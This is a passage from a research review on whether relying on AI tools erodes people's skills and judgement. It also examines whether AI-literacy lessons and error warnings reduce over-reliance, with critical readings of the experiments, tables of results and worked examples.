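Gilbert and colleagues found that people tend to choose reminders more often than would earn them the most points. *Trait anxiety does not correlate with metacognitive confidence or reminder usage* explains that people who underrate their memory set reminders for things they would have remembered anyway, but that misjudged ability does not account for the whole bias. Some of the rest may be sensible, because the calculation counts only points, and a person may choose to give up a few to avoid the effort of remembering. Researchers have tried to reduce the bias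 by training people to judge their own memory. In *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, Ngai and Gilbert (2026) describe the results as mixed.

Offloading clearly helps when the aid is reliable, the result matters and the person has a better use for the attention it frees. A nurse who writes down a dose is less likely to get it wrong and can think about the patient. The reminder task captures these benefits reasonably well, but it scores each choice only by the points it earns now. If remembering also exercised a skill the person would need later, remembering unaided would be the best choice more often, but the scoring would not reflect this. The omission hardly matters for coloured circles, but it matters a lot when a student asks a chatbot to do the homework.

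### How offloading could weaken skill

The simplest way is through lost practice. A programmer who never has to fix an error does not get better at fixing errors.

People may also process material less deeply when a tool does the hard part. Educational psychologists use "desirable difficulties" for work that feels slow and uncomfortable but makes learning last, such as testing oneself or taking notes. Choudhuri, Sanchez and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Less, Trusting More*, cite an experiment by Kreijkes and colleagues on secondary-school pupils. Those who relied on AI-generated notes found a comprehension task easier than those who wrote their own did, but they remembered less of the text.

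Finally, people may become less willing to keep trying. Liu and colleagues suggest two reasons. People who get used to answers arriving in seconds may come to feel that ordinary work takes unreasonably long. They may also get worse at judging their own ability, because they seldom work without AI and so have few chances to discover what they can do. If that makes them underconfident, the reminder research suggests they will offload even more. So far this vicious circle is a hypothesis. The experiments by Liu and colleagues measured only whether people solved problems and whether they gave up.

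### Fractions and reading after a few minutes of AI help

Liu and colleagues recruited all their participants online and paid them a flat fee, with no penalty for wrong answers. In the first experiment, people worked through 15 fraction problems of increasing difficulty. For the first 12, a randomly chosen group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given the model each problem and its solution beforehand, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". The AI then disappeared without warning, and everyone did the last three problems alone. Participants could skip any problem, and the researchers treated skipping as a sign of giving up.

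The second experiment repeated this with two improvements described below. The third used practice reading questions for the SAT, an American university entrance test, with AI help on five questions and none on the last three.

| Unaided test | Fractions, first experiment | Fractions, second experiment | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| People analysed | 305 | 585 | 168 |
| Solved, after using AI | 57% | 71% | 76% |
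| Solved, never had AI | 74% | 77% | 89% |
| Effect size for solving | −0.45 | −0.20 | −0.42 |
| Skipped, after using AI | 20% | 10% | 8% |
| Skipped, never had AI | 11% | 7% | 1% |
| Effect size for skipping | 0.27 | 0.10 | 0.42 |

The effect sizes are Cohen's d, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread of scores within them. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Every difference in the table is statistically significant except the one in skipping in the second experiment.

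The 17-point drop in the first experiment is probably too large. To remove people who could not do fractions, the researchers excluded anyone who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but people with the AI could pass by copying its answers. This rule, together with an attention check, removed 26% of the comparison group and only 3% of the AI group, so more weak students stayed in the AI group. In the second experiment, the researchers instead screened people with a short test before the AI appeared, and exclusions were about equal (12% and 13%). They also gave the comparison group a sidebar of worked examples and took it away before the final problems, so that both groups saw the screen change. With these corrections, the drop was 6 points, which is the better estimate for fractions. The evidence on giving up therefore comes mainly from the reading experiment.

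Even the improved comparison does not fully separate lost skill from annoyance. Losing a sidebar of examples that people have already seen is a much smaller loss than losing a machine that does the work. Because pay was flat, someone irritated by the change could skip ahead without losing money. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they tested people immediately and do not know whether the effect lasts for hours or days. Adults are unlikely to have forgotten how to do fractions in a quarter of an hour, so "reduced performance" describes the finding better than "lost skill".

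In the second experiment, the researchers also asked people in the AI group how they had used it. The 61% who said they mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems. The 27% who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as the comparison group. This fits the idea that copying answers causes the harm, but people chose how to use the AI. The 12% who reported not using it solved 89%. They did 12 points better than the comparison group after a nearly identical experience, so they were probably stronger or keener to begin with, although the short initial test had found no significant difference between the groups. The same kind of hidden difference could explain why people who asked for hints did better than people who asked for answers.

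### Learning school mathematics with and without guardrails

To test whether the type of help matters, Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2024) assigned it at random in a trial with nearly a thousand pupils at a Turkish high school, reported in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning*. The trial ran in about fifty classrooms in autumn 2023, according to PsyPost's *Unrestricted generative AI harms high school math learning*. Pupils had four 90-minute sessions, each with a practice period followed by problems they solved without help.

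The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* compares three groups of pupils. One group practised with their notes and textbook. A second also had GPT Base, a version of GPT-4 that behaved much like ordinary ChatGPT. A third had GPT Tutor, which, according to Knowledge at Wharton, used input from teachers and gave hints instead of answers. During practice, the GPT Base group scored 48% higher than the textbook group, and the GPT Tutor group scored 127% higher. When pupils then worked without AI, those who had used GPT Base scored 17% lower than those who had never had it. These figures are relative changes, not percentage points.

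GPT Tutor largely removed the harm, which is the best evidence that the design of an AI tool affects what people learn from it. Unlike GPT Base, the tutor gave hints and used teachers' material, and the trial cannot show which of these differences mattered more. Pupils who used the tutor did far better in practice than those who used the textbook, but no better when working unaided. Pupils and teachers who judged the tutor by the practice scores would therefore have greatly overestimated how much it taught. Some later experiments, including *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026), a trial with fraction arithmetic, try to change the user's behaviour instead of the tutor's.

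### Learning to program

Shen and Tamkin, who did their research at the AI company Anthropic and through its fellowship programme, ran a similar test on adults learning something new for work. They gave 52 experienced Python programmers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a code library none of them had used. Half had an AI assistant, based on GPT-4o, that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz on Trio without AI. The researchers used screen recordings to check that people followed the rules.

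The AI group averaged 50% on the quiz and the other group 67%, according to Techzine's *AI coding tools hinder skill development, research shows*. The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is about 15 percentage points rather than 17. The effect size was 0.74, larger than any in the experiments on fractions and reading, but with only 26 people in each group, the true figure could be considerably smaller or larger. Average completion times did not differ significantly, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant. All 26 people with AI finished the second task, while four of those without it ran out of time.

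The gap was widest on questions about debugging code. Screen recordings showed that people without AI ran into more errors and had to fix them alone. This supports the lost-practice explanation more directly than the other experiments do, because the skill that suffered most was the one the AI group had practised least.

The recordings also showed that people used the assistant in very different ways. Three patterns had average quiz scores between 24% and 39%: having it write all the code, gradually coming to depend on it, and repeatedly asking it to fix errors. Three others had averages between 65% and 86%: asking only about concepts, requesting explanations along with code, and generating code and then asking questions about it. Each pattern covered only two to seven people, and again they had chosen how to work, so the scores cannot establish that asking for explanations protects learning.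 Shen and Tamkin expect the loss to be greater with AI agents that write code without the user having to write questions, but they did not test this.

In both the school and coding trials, people were tested soon after using the AI, but some evidence suggests the harm can last longer. Choudhuri and colleagues describe a trial by Barcaui in which undergraduates given unrestricted access to ChatGPT for studying did substantially worse than other students on a test several weeks later.

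### Doctors who already have the skill

Losing a skill is different from failing to learn it. The best-known evidence of loss comes from endoscopists, doctors who examine the inside of the body with a camera. During a colonoscopy, they look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can become cancerous. AI systems can now mark suspicious areas on the screen during the procedure.

Budzyń and colleagues studied colonoscopies that 19 experienced endoscopists at four Polish centres performed without AI, comparing the three months before the centres introduced AI with the three months after. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports that the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 procedures before and 22.4% of 648 after, a drop of 6.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). After statistical adjustment, the odds of finding an adenoma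 were 0.69 times the odds before.

A missed adenoma can harm a patient, so a drop this size would be serious. But the study was observational, with no random assignment of doctors or patients and no comparison group of doctors who continued without AI over the same six months. The patients examined without AI after its introduction may have differed from earlier ones, or detection may have been falling for other reasons.

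A later Norwegian trial found no such decline. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. The researchers measured the share of procedures in which the endoscopists found at least one polyp of 5 mm or more.

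| | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced endoscopists | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced endoscopists | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

AI significantly improved detection among the inexperienced doctors while they had it. The researchers had expected some of this benefit to last after the AI was removed. But after adjusting for differences between patients, they found no significant difference in either group between detection before the doctors had AI and detection afterwards.

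This result makes lasting harm from a few months of AI use less likely but does not rule it out. For the experienced doctors, the odds after AI were 0.93 times the odds before, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. The interval excludes a drop as large as the main Polish estimate, but it just includes a fall from 28% to about 23%. The inexperienced doctors had about 17 more months of practice by the last phase, and ordinary improvement might have hidden some loss. Three of the seven also performed 25 procedures or fewer in that phase. Since the AI did not change how many polyps the experienced doctors found, they may have paid little attention to it and so offloaded little.

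The two studies also measured unassisted work under slightly different conditions. The Polish doctors were still using AI for some patients, while the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it altogether. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the decline may fade once the AI is gone. If so, the problem is less that doctors forget their skills than that they get used to the AI's help and look less carefully without it. Pedersen and colleagues also mention a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unassisted detection held steady after AI was introduced.

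### Four weeks of judging headlines

Few experiments have followed the same people for more than a day. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (Rani, Danry and colleagues, 2025) followed people for four weeks at the MIT Media Lab. At weeks 0, 2 and 4, participants judged whether news headlines and their images were real or AI-generated. Each time, they judged four items alone, discussed them with a chatbot that tried to persuade them of the right answer, and judged them again. They then judged new items alone. Of the 105 people who started, 67 completed the study and passed the attention checks.

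Talking to the chatbot raised accuracy by about 21 percentage points on the items discussed. But accuracy on the new items at the end of each session fell by 15.3 points between week 0 and week 4. Almost all of the decline came from people increasingly taking fake items to be real. They recognised real items about as well as before.

The paper's conclusion that AI undermines long-term judgement goes further than this evidence. Accuracy at the start of each session, before people had spoken to the chatbot that day, is a better measure of lasting skill, as the paper notes. It fell by 6.8 points, but the confidence interval ran from a fall of 15.3 to a rise of 1.7, so the study does not establish that people got worse. The sharper decline at the end of sessions could reflect tiredness or the habit of leaving the work to the chatbot. The study also had no group that judged headlines for four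 weeks without AI, and people might have become bored and careless anyway.

An earlier experiment by the same team, *Can dialogues with AI systems help humans better discern visual misinformation?* (2025), found neither gain nor loss in unaided skill. Eighty people improved from about 60% to 90% while the chatbot helped them, then went back to 60% on new items. Together the two studies are good evidence that persuading people of the right answer does not teach them to find it, but much weaker evidence that it leaves them worse off. Some research on writing also shows a lack of lasting gain rather than a loss of skill. Shen and Tamkin cite an experiment by Wu and colleagues in which AI improved people's emails and social media posts, but the improvement disappeared when they next wrote alone.

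People are also poor judges of whether they are learning. In the four-week study, 18 of the 67 participants were sceptical of the chatbot at the start but said by the end that it had taught them to spot false information, although the group as a whole had not improved.

### Surveys of AI use and critical thinking

Some of the most alarming figures about AI and thinking come from surveys. Gerlich (2025), in *AI Tools in Society*, surveyed 666 people in the United Kingdom and found that heavier AI users scored lower on critical thinking. Choudhuri and colleagues surveyed 299 science and engineering students at five North American universities. Students whose reported AI use was one standard deviation higher scored 0.66 standard deviations lower on reflection, 0.41 lower on critical thinking and 0.21 lower on the need to understand things. Students who trusted AI more also used it more.

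Both papers have measurement problems. Choudhuri and colleagues asked students to describe their own habits but didn't test their reasoning. A student who says "I rarely question what I read" may be worse at reasoning than others, or only more candid. Gerlich's 23-question survey combined self-ratings with some assessment of skills. Gerlich recruited respondents through social media, and 48% had doctorates, so the sample was far from typical of the country. The paper also gives the correlation between AI use and critical thinking, its main result, as −0.49 in one table and −0.68 in another. AI use would account statistically for 24% of the variation in critical thinking scores if the first value is right, and 46% if the second is.

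The main problem is that a correlation does not show what caused what, and better measurement would not solve it. People may turn to AI more often because they already dislike hard thinking. This is quite plausible, since in Shaw and Nave's experiments, people who enjoy thinking problems through were less likely to follow wrong advice. Another factor, such as age, may also affect both AI use and thinking. In Gerlich's survey, younger people used AI more and scored lower on critical thinking, but they might have scored lower even without AI.

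A made-up example shows how large a misleading correlation can be. Suppose 100 students are short of time, 100 are not, and AI has no effect on how they think. Of the hurried students, 80 use AI heavily and 30% reflect on their work. Of the others, 20 use AI heavily and 70% reflect on their work.

| | Heavy AI users | Light AI users |
|---|---|---|
| Hurried students who reflect | 24 of 80 | 6 of 20 |
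| Unhurried students who reflect | 14 of 20 | 56 of 80 |
| All students who reflect | 38% | 62% |

Heavy users are 24 percentage points less likely to reflect, even though AI changed nobody's behaviour. A researcher who asked about time pressure could discover this by comparing hurried students only with other hurried students. But researchers can adjust only for the factors their survey covers, and no survey covers them all.

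Gerlich argues that offloading explains the link, because people who used AI more also offloaded more, and those who offloaded more scored lower. But the analysis assumes that AI use leads to offloading and offloading leads to lower scores, which is what it is supposed to establish. The survey's measure of offloading, the use of digital devices for memory and problem-solving, also overlaps heavily with AI use. Choudhuri and colleagues acknowledge that they found associations, not causes, but they describe usage as "affecting" students' habits throughout the paper.

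Teachers also have trouble isolating AI's effect when they compare homework with exam results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) describes a pilot in which students scored much higher on assignments where they could use AI than in supervised exams without it. The assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so it is unclear how much of the gap was due to AI.

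The surveys are still useful for showing who might be at risk and what to test next. But a randomised trial with a 6-point difference is stronger evidence that AI weakens thinking than a survey with a correlation of −0.68.

### When the tool is always there

One objection to all of these experiments is that they test people without AI, a situation they will rarely face. Someone who always has AI available needs to do well with it, and a fall in unaided performance may not harm them. The four-week study partly supports this view. People's accuracy with the chatbot's help was only about 3 points lower in week 4 than in week 0, while their unaided accuracy at the end of sessions fell by 15 points.

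Liu and colleagues answer that people need basic skills to acquire more advanced ones. A child who never masters fractions will struggle with algebra, even with a calculator. This argument is strong for schoolchildren but weaker for the adults Liu's team tested, most of whom will never need algebra again.

For adults, a more important concern is checking the AI's work. Shen and Tamkin tested debugging and code reading because programmers need both to catch mistakes in AI-written code. In the formula for deciding whether to check an answer, less skill lowers the chance that a check will catch an error. If that chance falls from 90% to 45%, each check is worth half as much, so people have less reason to check and get even less practice. How much this matters depends on the AI's error rate. If one answer in five is wrong, the skill to find errors is worth a lot of effort to maintain, but if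 only one in ten thousand is wrong, most people could use the practice time better elsewhere, unless a single error could kill someone.

The four-week study could not detect this harm, because the researchers had removed the six news items that their chatbot got wrong. None of these experiments tested the reply fairly, which would require letting people's unaided skill decline and then measuring how well they did with an AI that sometimes made mistakes.

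AI may also be unavailable more often than people expect. The Polish endoscopists performed 648 colonoscopies without AI in the three months after their centres introduced it, and those patients relied entirely on the doctor's unaided skill.

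## Lessons about AI and warnings that it errs

The easiest way to stop people from accepting wrong answers is to tell them that AI makes mistakes. Schools do this in lessons, and chatbot companies do it in small print beside the conversation. In the checking formula, these warnings are meant to correct people's estimate of the chance that an answer is wrong.

People can't work out which answers to check from an average error rate. Suppose a chatbot gets 10 of 100 answers wrong, and 8 of the 10 errors are among the 20 answers that cite court cases. A person who knows only the average and has time to check 20 answers will choose more or less at random and find about 2 errors. A person who knows that the chatbot is bad at citing cases will check those 20 answers and find 8. A lesson that is accurate about how often AI errs can therefore be of little use if it doesn't cover which kinds of answers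 are most likely to be wrong.

The European Union's AI Act, as amended in July 2026, requires organisations that supply or use AI systems to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy. AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026) notes that they need not guarantee that each person reaches a certain level. For high-risk systems, Article 14 also requires suppliers to help the people overseeing these systems stay aware of automation bias, but the deadlines for high-risk systems have moved to 2027 and 2028, according to the law firm Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

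### A four-minute text about ChatGPT

*Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations* (Puppart and Aru, 2025) describes two early experiments with short texts. In 2021, Chiang and Yin found that people over-relied less after reading a brief caution that an AI performs worse on unfamiliar kinds of data. In 2023, Morrill and Noetel reported that a five-minute text about AI reduced both over-reliance and under-reliance. Earlier experiments had used simulated AI systems, so Puppart and Aru tried a similar text with real answers from ChatGPT.

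One study analysed 36 final-year students at Estonian high schools. All of them read a short introduction to ChatGPT and its strengths. A randomly chosen 19 then read about how ChatGPT predicts the next word, how to write good prompts and what it tends to get wrong, with screenshots of real mistakes. These students spent 4.3 minutes reading on average, and the other 17 spent 0.9 minutes. Everyone then saw eight maths puzzles, each with a screenshot of ChatGPT's solution, which was right for four puzzles and wrong for four. Students either used ChatGPT's answer or rejected it and chose from four others.

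| | Read the lesson | Read only the introduction |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 37 of 76 (48.7%) | 38 of 68 (55.9%) |
| Right answers rejected | 28 of 76 (36.8%) | 13 of 68 (19.1%) |
| Discrimination (d′) | 0.4 | 0.7 |
| Response bias (c) | −0.2 | −0.5 |

The rise in under-reliance was statistically significant and the fall in over-reliance was not, but both estimates are very imprecise because there were so few students. The 95% confidence interval for over-reliance runs from a fall of about 27 percentage points to a rise of about 13, and the one for under-reliance runs from a rise of about 2 points to a rise of about 33. The experiment therefore cannot show that the lesson had no effect on over-reliance, although the paper's title suggests this. It is better evidence that a lesson can make people reject right answers, but the difference was about 0.7 of a puzzle per student.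 Puppart and Aru also excluded five students for reading the lesson in under 30 seconds. No one in the other group could be excluded for this reason, so the two groups may no longer have been equally careful.

One reasonable explanation is that the lesson made students generally distrustful. Puppart and Aru doubt this because distrust should have reduced over-reliance too, but over-reliance did fall by 7 points, and the data are compatible with a much larger fall. Students who took longer to decide accepted fewer wrong answers but also rejected more right ones, though the lesson did not make students take longer.

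The students could do little with what they had learned. The text recommended asking ChatGPT the same question several times and looking facts up elsewhere, but they had only a fixed screenshot to judge. It also warned, correctly, that ChatGPT makes mistakes in mathematics and logic, but this applied equally to all eight puzzles. It added that these errors appear unpredictably. Students who believed the text had reason to doubt every answer, but it gave them no way to tell which four were wrong.

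Doubt also seldom led students to the right answer. When they rejected a wrong answer from ChatGPT, they solved the puzzle in 22 of 69 cases (32%), compared with the 25% expected from guessing among the four remaining options. When they rejected a right answer, they could not solve the puzzle, because the researchers had removed ChatGPT's answer from the options. If both groups solved the puzzles equally often after rejecting a wrong answer, the lesson group averaged about 3.2 right answers out of eight and the other group about 3.8. The harm would probably be smaller in everyday use, where a person who doubts a right answer can work through the problem and return to that answer.

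Lessons like this one also go out of date. For their October 2024 experiment, Puppart and Aru used errors that GPT-4o had made on puzzles meant for 13- and 14-year-olds. Today's leading models would rarely get such puzzles wrong, so a student who learned from the same screenshots now would overestimate how often these models err.

### "20% wrong" or "80% correct"

A warning can also give the error rate as a number. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, tested whether it matters how people are given that number. Participants played doctors diagnosing an invented disease from pictures of tissue with dark and light cells. Whether a sample was positive depended only on which colour was more common. For the first 60 samples, a simulated AI displayed its diagnosis above the picture. It was right on 50 samples and wrong on 10. All 10 errors were on one kind of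 sample, in which the two colours were fairly close (60% to 40%). Participants then judged 25 more samples without the AI.

This design measures whether people follow the AI's wrong diagnoses while they have it, and whether they keep making the same mistake without it.

In the first experiment, 175 university students read that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. The second and third experiments used a general warning instead. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of sample that the AI always got wrong.

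| | Errors with the AI | Errors later, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 1: "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: no information | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 2: general warning | 17% | 14% |
| Experiment 2: no warning | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 3: general warning | 32% | 15% |
| Experiment 3: no warning | 35% | 24% |
| Experiment 3: warning, never had AI | 4% | 6% |

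The results of the first experiment are in the expected order, but they do not establish that the wording matters. Vicente and Matute compared the groups at each stage and found only one significant difference, between the "20% wrong" group and the group given no information, in the second half of the period with AI. The "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups did not differ significantly at any stage. The paper nevertheless concludes that emphasising errors works better than emphasising accuracy, on the grounds that only the "20% wrong" group differed significantly from the uninformed group. That does not follow, because the two informed groups could still be much alike. The wording may still have had an effect, since the two informed groups were 7 points apart and the groups were small.

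Earlier research on wording is also divided. Vicente and Matute cite experiments by Kim and Song in which people accepted less of an AI's advice after learning its accuracy, whether they were told it was wrong 20% of the time or right 80% of the time. But Lacson and colleagues found in 2005 that wording affected how people used an automated aid for spotting letters.

After the task, the students estimated how often the AI had been wrong. The true figure was 17%. Students who had read "20% wrong" said 27%, those who had read "80% correct" said 35%, and those who had read nothing said 22%. The uninformed students had the most accurate idea of the error rate but still followed the most wrong diagnoses. The students gave these estimates after seeing 60 samples, so the information may have changed what they believed at the start. But by the end, knowing roughly how often the AI failed had not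 been enough to protect the uninformed students.

### A general warning

In the second experiment, 198 people recruited online read that AI can help reduce human error in diagnosis. Half also read that AI systems can be biased and can make wrong recommendations. This warning gave no numbers and no hint of which samples to watch. Even so, the warned group followed the AI's wrong diagnoses 17% of the time, compared with 30% in the other group. The difference between the groups was significant over the whole task.

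The third experiment repeated this with 243 people, and the same warning made almost no difference while the AI was on (32% against 35%). The two results could easily differ by chance, because each group had only 80 to 100 people. Pooling the two experiments, with more weight on the more precise one, gives a modest reduction of about 9 percentage points, from a warning that takes almost no effort to give.

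The third experiment also included people who read the warning but never had an AI. They misjudged only 4% of those samples, while people with the AI made about eight times as many errors on them even after a warning. On all 60 samples, people without AI were right about 97% of the time and the AI was right 83% of the time, so almost everyone who had the AI would have done best to ignore it. Participants had also practised the task with feedback beforehand, which gave them some evidence of how well they could do it.

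More than 80% of the participants with AI in the third experiment said they had noticed errors, and both the warned and unwarned groups put the error rate at about 20%. Vicente and Matute suggest that people may follow an AI against their own judgement to avoid being blamed for contradicting it. A simpler possible explanation is that participants earned a flat £1.30 and so lost nothing by copying the AI's label.

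### Mistakes that outlast the AI

People who had used the AI kept making its characteristic mistake after the researchers switched it off. In the third experiment, those who had not been warned then misjudged 24% of the relevant samples, compared with 6% for people who had never had AI. This harm differs from the lost practice described earlier because these people had learned a wrong rule, or at least a bias, from the AI.

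The warned group misjudged 15%, exactly halfway between the other two groups. Only the unwarned group differed significantly from those who had never had AI, which Vicente and Matute take as evidence that the warning protected people. But the warned and unwarned groups did not differ significantly from each other. The second experiment is better evidence of protection. Without the AI, its warned group misjudged 14% of these samples and its unwarned group 28%, and the warning helped about as much without the AI as with it.

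The protection did not clearly extend to new cases. Some of the later samples had equal numbers of dark and light cells, so they had no right answer. In the second experiment, warned people classified 59% of these in the direction of the AI's old mistake and unwarned people 66%, a difference that chance could explain.

The warnings did no visible harm in any of the three experiments, as warned and unwarned people did about equally well on the samples that the AI had labelled correctly. This is the opposite of what happened to the Estonian students. Vicente and Matute still caution that a warning could create excessive distrust elsewhere, and cite an experiment by Gaba and colleagues in which people trusted a fair model less after reading that it might be biased.

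### A call for scepticism

A stronger message might ask people to question each piece of advice. Peters and Scharlau (2025), in *Interacting with fallible AI*, tested such a message in four small experiments with 131 people in total. Some participants sorted abstract shapes into two types, and others judged whether pictures were real or AI-generated. Everyone first did the task alone. In a second session, they judged 216 images with advice from a simulated AI. The advice was right about 90% of the time at first, got steadily worse until it was right less than half the time, and then recovered.

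Before the second session, about half the participants read that the AI was very good at the task but might make some errors, and that they should use its advice. The others also read that people can often spot such errors, that their intuition was a useful guide, and that they should stay cautious and decide for themselves when to rely on the AI.

The two groups behaved almost identically. Those given the sceptical instruction accepted 44.2% of wrong advice and 85.1% of right advice, and the others accepted 46.0% and 85.9%. Their ability to tell right advice from wrong, measured as d′, was about 1.2 in both groups. An analysis that accounted for how well each person had done alone found that the sceptical group gained slightly less from right advice and showed no clear reduction in harm from wrong advice. There were signs of a benefit in only one of the four experiments.

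This is a fairly weak test of warnings in general, because both groups read that the AI might err, one in an emphatic warning and the other in a mild one. Participants also read their warning only once, before a long series of images. Peters and Scharlau note that in another experiment, a disclaimer that stayed on the screen throughout did reduce over-reliance.

Participants noticed the AI getting worse. Their trust fell and their distrust rose during the bad phase, and neither returned to its earlier level when the advice improved. But their performance with the AI and their self-reported use of its advice did return to their earlier levels, so lower trust did not mean less reliance.

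### A workshop on questioning the answers

In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine*, Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026) examined a two-hour workshop in a study of 116 pupils aged about 13 to 15 at a French middle school. The workshop covered how language models produce text and why they fail. Pupils also worked in small groups on prompts for various tasks. They predicted whether each prompt would get a good answer, tried it, judged the result and revised the prompt if necessary.

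Two days later, the pupils solved six science problems with a chatbot, mostly GPT-4o mini. Each problem came with a suggested prompt. Three prompts contained the information the chatbot needed, and three left out something important, making a vague or incomplete answer likely. Pupils could use the suggested prompt or write their own. They then judged the chatbot's answer, asked further questions if they wished, and wrote a final answer in their own words.

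| | Workshop (76 pupils) | No workshop (40 pupils) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the incomplete prompts | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Used the complete prompts | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Asked a follow-up question after using an incomplete prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| Final score out of 20 | 11.4 | 10.3 |

The difference in follow-up questions is the largest and most convincing. Pupils from the workshop used fewer of the incomplete prompts, and the difference for complete prompts was not significant. This is only weak evidence that they were better at telling the two kinds of prompt apart, because the workshop's effect did not differ significantly between them. The pupils' d′ for telling the prompts apart also did not differ significantly (0.53 with the workshop and 0.28 without). When judging the chatbot's answers, however, workshop pupils distinguished significantly better between answers to complete and incomplete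 prompts.

In the study by Clerc and colleagues, the school's timetable determined which classes attended the workshop, rather than random assignment, so one group may have had stronger science pupils or better teachers. In addition, 27 pupils attended the workshop but missed the test. Both problems could explain a gap of one point in the final score. They are less likely to explain why workshop pupils asked follow-up questions twice as often, since those pupils had practised doing so.

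The measures also differ from those in the other experiments. Rejecting a poor prompt does not measure over-reliance, because there is no AI output to accept yet. Pupils had the chatbot throughout the test, so it did not measure their unaided performance.

Pupils who had not attended the workshop scored about 4 points out of 20 lower when they replaced a complete prompt with their own than when they used the one supplied. Workshop pupils who needlessly replaced the prompt scored no lower, apparently because they could write a good one themselves. This helps to explain the Estonian results, since the students there had no such way to recover after rejecting a right answer.

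### Which questions to ask, and when to resist persuasion

Another kind of lesson teaches people which questions not to ask a chatbot. *Can co-designed educational interventions help consumers think critically* reports a randomised trial of two short lessons, an animation and a set of images, with 592 Australian adults who had used ChatGPT but had not been to university. Participants rated how likely they were to ask ChatGPT health questions. For riskier questions, which would normally need a clinician's judgement, the average rating was 3.12 out of 5 without a lesson, 2.69 after the images and 2.42 after the animation. The lessons did not change people's willingness to ask lower-risk questions.

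This is the selective change a good lesson should produce. But the trial measured intentions, and people who have just learned that some questions are risky know which response is expected of them. At home, with a worrying test result and no appointment for two weeks, they may ask the AI anyway. The trial also did not examine whether people became better at judging the AI's answers.

Fan, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Train Yourself as an LLM*, tried to teach people how a chatbot works by having them act out its training. In a tutorial of about 15 minutes, participants predicted the next word in a text, then imitated model answers to questions, then chose between answers based on what people would prefer. They saw a score change as they "learned". Some examples dealt with persuasion, such as a chatbot's use of emotional appeals. A comparison group watched a video on the history of AI.

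The 274 participants then talked to a chatbot that tried to get them to donate to a charity, hand over money for no good reason or book a particular hotel. The odds of being persuaded were 42% lower among people who had done the tutorial. If half of the comparison group had given in, about 37% of the tutorial group would have. The effect was only just statistically significant, and the participants knew they would not lose real money.

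Persuasion also differs from over-reliance, because giving to a charity is not a wrong answer. Persuasion was less successful in the tutorial group for all three requests, including the charity's, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial may have made people more resistant to requests in general, whether manipulative or legitimate. They see signs of discernment in the amounts people agreed to pay. On average, people in the tutorial group who gave to the charity offered more than those in the comparison group ($72 against $63), while those who gave in to the request for money offered less ($43 against $61). But these averages cover only people who agreed to pay, and the tutorial may have changed which people agreed.

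The tutorial raised people's scores on a questionnaire about their own AI literacy, but those scores did not predict who resisted persuasion. Neither did trust in AI, which fell by about the same amount in both groups. Clerc and colleagues also found that pupils' questionnaire scores were unrelated to how well they did with the chatbot. A school or employer that evaluates its training with a questionnaire may therefore learn very little about what people will do.

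### Do general warnings only make people more suspicious?

One explanation for these mixed results is that general warnings make people less willing to accept any answer, while specific information helps them tell right answers from wrong ones. Five of the experiments provide enough data to test the first half of this explanation. Each pair of figures in the table shows the result without the lesson or warning, then with it. For the tissue samples, the rejection rates come from equally hard samples that the AI judged correctly.

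| | Wrong answers accepted | Right answers rejected | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text about ChatGPT | 56% → 49% | 19% → 37% | 0.7 → 0.4 |
| Call for scepticism | 46% → 44% | 14% → 15% | 1.2 → 1.2 |
| Tissue samples, "20% wrong" | 29% → 13% | 5% → 7% | 2.2 → 2.6 |
| Tissue samples, general warning (experiment 2) | 30% → 17% | 6% → 6% | 2.1 → 2.5 |
| Tissue samples, general warning (experiment 3) | 35% → 32% | 3% → 5% | 2.3 → 2.1 |

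A general warning can improve people's ability to discriminate between right and wrong answers, even though it doesn't tell them where the errors are. In Experiment 2, people who got the warning accepted only 17% of wrong answers. They rejected 6% of right answers, the same as people without the warning. If the warning had only made them more suspicious, they would have rejected about 13% of right answers. Suspicion alone would increase rejections of both right and wrong answers and leave d′ the same. The text about ChatGPT comes closest to this pattern, although d′ fell.

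The second half of the explanation is plausible but has hardly been tested. People told that an AI is wrong on 20% of samples still don't know which ones. Chiang and Yin's caution about unfamiliar data did give people something to look for, and over-reliance fell. The health lessons also changed intentions only for the riskier questions. But none of these experiments compared specific information with a general warning.

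The results better fit another explanation, that a warning helps if people can find the right answer once they start to doubt the AI. Anyone who looked properly at the tissue samples could see which colour was more common, so doubt exposed the AI's errors without losing people any right answers. The Estonian students could seldom solve the puzzles that ChatGPT had got wrong, so doubt mostly lost them right answers. In the checking formula, a warning raises the perceived chance of an error, but not the chance that a check will catch one.

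This explanation rests on comparing experiments that also differ in participants' ages, message length and how often the AI was wrong. It also does not account for all the results. The same warning had much less effect in experiment 3 than in experiment 2, and the Estonian students who read the lesson spent no longer on each decision, so there is no sign that the lesson made them check more. A proper test would give people the same warning before an easy task and a hard one.

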